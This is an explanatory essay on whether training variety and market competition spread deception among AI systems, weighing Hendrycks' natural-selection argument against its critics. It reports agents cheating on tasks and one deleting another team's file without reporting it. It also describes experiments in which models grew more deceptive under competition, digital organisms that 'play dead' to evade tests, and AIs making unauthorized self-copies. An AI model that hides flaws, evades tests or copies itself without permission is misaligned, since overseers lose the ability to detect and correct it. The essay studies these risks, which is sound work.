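*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If a developer spreads 10,000 training steps evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them has 1,000 steps in which to grow. With 1,000 environments, it has just 10. A strategy that works everywhere, such as working out what the grader will reward, benefits from all 10,000 steps in both cases. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very unlikely and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough.

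Developers often add variety to training so that a system can't rely on narrow tricks. If the hypothesis is right, this may instead teach the system a general strategy of pleasing its grader. The toy model concerns reward-seeking, though, which leads to deception only where misleading the grader earns more reward than doing the job.

### How much models differ

Pressure toward cheating affects some models more than others. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports much higher rates for Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). The estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated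 in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. But this uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap between the best and worst models.

Much of this cheating isn't clearly deception. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

Differences this large suggest that cheating depends heavily on how developers train their models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. According to the news site CyberScoop, the institute found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and its researchers also attribute the cheating to training techniques. Hendrycks' claim that more capable systems will be better at gaming evaluations could still be true, because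 a model can get better at cheating without doing it more often. If so, low cheating rates would be harder to interpret, since a model that cheats undetected could get the same score as one that rarely cheats.

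## How competition among AI systems can spread deception

After AI systems are trained, companies, governments and ordinary users choose which ones to use, and their choices can make deception more common even if no single system becomes more deceptive.

### Lewontin's conditions

Hendrycks bases this part of his argument on three conditions for natural selection that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated in 1970. Individuals must differ in their traits (variation), later individuals must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread more than others (differential fitness). The conditions don't require genes, and Hendrycks also applies them to car designs, languages and scientific theories.

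Hendrycks expects variation because an army and a marketing department need different things from AI and will adapt general models to their own purposes. Current models differ widely in how often they cheat, which suggests that they already vary in traits close to deception. Traits can be retained even though the systems don't reproduce, because developers often base a new version on an old one. Even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse architectures, data and training environments that worked before. Systems also differ in fitness, because people adopt some more than others. Hendrycks lists several traits that could lead to wider adoption, including merely appearing useful. A system that convinces its owner it is more valuable than it is may spread as widely as one that really is that valuable.

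In an appendix, Hendrycks adds a requirement from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith that the trait itself must be part of the reason some individuals spread more than others. If a deceptive model becomes popular only because it is cheap, deception becomes more common by luck, and a cheap honest rival could reverse the trend. Hendrycks therefore also needs reasons to think that deceiving people itself helps a system spread.

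### Why deception might help a system spread

Hendrycks thinks that AI systems with weaker constraints will tend to outperform stricter ones because they have more options. In his fictional scenario, careful companies instruct their systems not to break the law, while less responsible companies instruct theirs not to get caught. A system with the weaker rule can do everything its rival can, and although it may seldom break the law, it gains an advantage when doing so would help and nobody would notice. The same reasoning applies to a rule against lying. The argument assumes that the system judges its chances of getting caught well, and that customers don't care which rule it follows. The strict rule has an advantage of its own, since customers who know that a system never lies can rely on it without checking.

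Concealment helps more directly, because people are less likely to shut down a system that hides its faults. Hendrycks expects that few systems will have this ability at first and that it will become more common as people remove the others. The common cuckoo, which he cites as an example of deception in nature, shows that this process doesn't require a plan. It lays its eggs in other birds' nests, and the hosts raise the chicks as their own. Hosts throw out many of the eggs they recognize as foreign, so the cuckoo eggs that look most like the hosts' own are more likely to hatch.

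Hendrycks argues that checking whether a system reports its beliefs honestly would not stop deception from spreading, because selection can also favor self-deception. He draws on the biologist Robert Trivers, who holds that people evolved to deceive themselves because those who believe their own falsehoods give no sign of lying. Hendrycks cites a survey in which 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field. The survey shows that people overrate themselves, but not that they evolved to do so in order to fool others. A system with false beliefs about itself will also make mistakes, which should make it less likely to be selected wherever people can check its results.

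Hendrycks also notes that stable biological populations often contain a mix of deceivers and honest individuals. A false signal usually works less well as it becomes more common, because its targets grow wary. Selection could therefore keep deception at a moderate level among AI systems without spreading it to all of them.

### A worked case

Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation but doesn't write it out. In full it reads:

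*w̄* · Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* · Δ*z*)

Here *z* is a system's value for some trait, and *w* is its fitness, the number of copies it has in the next round. A bar marks an average. Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance, which is positive if systems with more of the trait have more copies. The last term measures changes in the trait between a system and its copies, weighted by fitness, and is zero if the copies are exact.

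In an invented population of 100 flawed systems, 10 conceal their flaws. The variable *z* is 1 for a concealer and 0 for the rest, so its average is the share of concealers. After a review, people keep 90% of the concealers and 50% of the systems with open flaws, which leaves 9 concealers and 45 others. The share of concealers rises from 10% to 16.7%. The equation gives the same result. Average fitness is 0.54, the covariance is 0.09 − 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.036, and dividing 0.036 by 0.54 gives a rise of 6.7 percentage points.

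This compares concealers only with other flawed systems. Now add 100 well-behaved systems, of which people keep 95% in each round:

| Round | Concealers | Open flaws | Well-behaved | Concealers among flawed systems | Concealers among all systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 45 | 95 | 16.7% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 81.5 | 53.8% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 59.9 | 97.5% | 5.5% |
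| 20 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 35.8 | almost 100% | 3.3% |

Systems that hide their flaws decline relative to well-behaved systems from the first round. Their share of the whole population grows for a while, only because systems with visible flaws disappear faster, and then shrinks. By round 10, nearly all the remaining flaws are hidden, so reviewers would find almost no flaws even though more than one in twenty systems still had one.

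For concealers to take over, deception must also win them extra copies, for instance by attracting customers. With these numbers, each surviving concealer would need at least 5.6% more copies than a surviving well-behaved system. If it had 10% more, the ratio of concealers to well-behaved systems would double about every 17 rounds. Escaping removal is not enough, so Hendrycks' stronger prediction, that the most successful systems will be deceptive, requires deception to beat honest good performance.

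In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had drawn extreme conclusions without a formal model. He asked for a model in which people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, and can use contracts to give the systems incentives, as employers do with workers. If the systems shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them. Cowen is right that Hendrycks' verbal argument leaves the outcome open, since a small change in the invented numbers above reverses it. But neither feature guarantees honesty, because a system that only appears useful can also please its owner, and a contract can reward only what the owner can observe. A more elaborate model would still need an estimate of how much deception people detect.

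### Breeders and markets

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and when a dog attacks people, its owners often kill it or prevent it from breeding. This selection has produced the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich count AI systems as domesticated so far, because humans still control their reproduction. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself.

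Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. They argue that he uses Lewontin's minimal definition to show that selection applies to AI, then draws conclusions that follow only from blind selection, in which nobody chooses with a purpose. They also doubt that AI development closely resembles evolution in the wild. Companies borrow ideas from their rivals, which mixes lines of descent, and engineers make large planned changes, whereas changes in nature are mostly small and random.

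In appendix A.2 of his paper, Hendrycks argues that competition determines much of what people select. If one company breeds unselfish systems by sacrificing some performance, a less careful rival may overtake it. People may also come to depend on a system so heavily that they can no longer remove it, much as nobody could now shut down the internet and rebuild it more securely. He adds that anyone who considers natural selection negligible must show either that it won't occur or that AI systems will adapt slowly, vary little and face little competition.

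Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and a serious accident can ruin them. Hendrycks also praises American aviation, where deaths fell by 95% in 20 years, though he credits regulation. The comparison works well for faults that people notice, such as an AI system deleting a customer's files, but less well for deception, because an airline cannot hide a crash from its passengers, while a successfully deceived customer stays satisfied.

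Breeders can remove a trait only if they can detect it and want it gone. Even if a company can detect deception, it may not want to remove deception that increases sales. Boudry and Friederich allow for this when they warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou tested the effect of competition by having small language models write competing sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Other language models played the audience and chose between the messages, and El and Zou then trained the writing models on this feedback. In the results they highlight, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more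 disinformation. This happened even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

This is domestication by Boudry and Friederich's standard, since the researchers controlled the training and no model copied itself. The experiment shows that selection under human control can increase deception when the criterion is popularity. It doesn't establish that the false statements persuaded the audience, because a livelier style might have increased both sales and exaggeration. The simulated customers also couldn't return a product or warn their friends, and in a real market those responses would make deception less profitable. The selection took place among messages within training, so the study is only indirect evidence about competition between finished systems.

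### Where the first deceiver comes from

Boudry and Friederich consider a system intelligent enough to work out how people select AI systems. If it were already somewhat selfish, it might hide its selfishness to avoid removal, and they agree that such a system would try to subvert its own domestication. But they write that deceptive intentions "already seem to presuppose selfishness", which is what natural selection was supposed to explain, so the argument risks becoming circular. A Darwinian explanation would also need selfishness to increase slightly in each of many generations without provoking developers to select against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

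The objection holds against using selection alone to explain the first scheming system. The worked case also started with 10 concealers. But selection doesn't have to create the variants it spreads. Training can supply them, as when a model learns to write convincing wrong answers because evaluators approve them. Such a model conceals its errors without any selfish aim, and customers who don't notice those errors may prefer it to a rival whose errors are obvious.

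An experiment with digital organisms shows that concealment can evolve without prior intention. These organisms are small programs that copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and compete for computing time. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist studying how they cope with high mutation rates, wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster, so he tested mutants in a separate environment and eliminated those that did. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and "play dead" there by pausing replication, which let them survive and keep replicating outside the test. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI policy, retells this case from a 2018 collection of such cases by Joel Lehman and colleagues.

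Ofria then randomized the inputs of the test environment to make it harder to recognize. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication, so some of them passed the test and kept their advantage outside it.

No organism understood the test or wanted to survive it, so the circularity objection doesn't apply. Ofria controlled only part of the selection. He decided what would fail the test, but the programs reproduced by themselves, which current commercial AI systems generally don't do. The case is good evidence that testing can produce systems that evade the test when those systems copy themselves, but it is weaker evidence about models whose developers decide which version to release next.

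Boudry considers this difference decisive. In biology, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that a deployed language model gains no such benefit, because its future spread does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. He quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who observes that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems under pressure to survive.

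Hendrycks' idea of retention already covers Drexler's point. If a company finds that a misleading model keeps more subscribers and trains the next one in the same way, the training method spreads, and the tendency to mislead spreads with it. Boudry therefore goes too far in denying any link between deception and spread, although the strength of the link is an open question. He makes a better argument in an earlier essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, where he points out that AI companies respond to deceptive behavior by retraining their models, so deception lowers fitness. This is true of the deception they discover, but any they miss escapes this pressure, just as it escapes penalties in training.

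### Systems that copy themselves

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems reproduce without human supervision and compete for money and computing power. They say such systems would have "gone feral", like farm animals that escape and breed in the wild. Over many generations, selection could then produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. Even then, Boudry and Friederich think a very intelligent system might plan its own successors, leaving little to blind selection.

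The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think this case is getting closer. Their 2026 paper *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, is about AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. Its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments.

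They find little reassurance in the comparison with domestication. As Boudry quotes them, farmers select animals and crops for traits that don't affect how easy they are to control, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive capacity, "closing the very gap that enables human control". Selection also continues after release. A company may select docile systems, but platforms may then select systems that increase engagement or evade filters, and criminals may select systems that attack others.

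Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. He regards selection by platforms and criminals as breeding by people with bad aims, comparable to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive. He also argues that many breeders with different wishes should produce many kinds of AI system, as they have with dogs. This is a fair objection to the idea that all AI systems will come to seek dominance, but it is weaker against the spread of deception, because breeders who want different things, such as votes, sales or clicks, may all find that misleading people helps.

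The two sides also disagree about how close current research is to an ecosystem. Müller and colleagues point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites AI agents and tests the new versions. Boudry counts it as breeding because human-designed coding tests largely determine which agents may produce offspring.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeding can also go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behavior and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorized copies. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. But they argue that deception gives a system leverage over people, which could help it gain the ability to replicate with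 inherited variation. Deception that first arose in training could therefore lead to uncontrolled selection, which might favor more deception.

Copying alone would not be enough for this. The copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and keep finding computers to run on for many generations. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to measure when a system has acquired these abilities, since the line between breeder and ecosystem is otherwise hard to enforce. Müller and his co-authors want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under centralized human control. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says this control must be "absolute and complete".

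They demand complete control because partial control selects for evasion, as widespread antibiotic use selects for resistant bacteria. If people hunted self-copying AI systems and found most of them, the survivors would be those best at hiding. Boudry accepts this and supports a ban on releasing such systems. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe.
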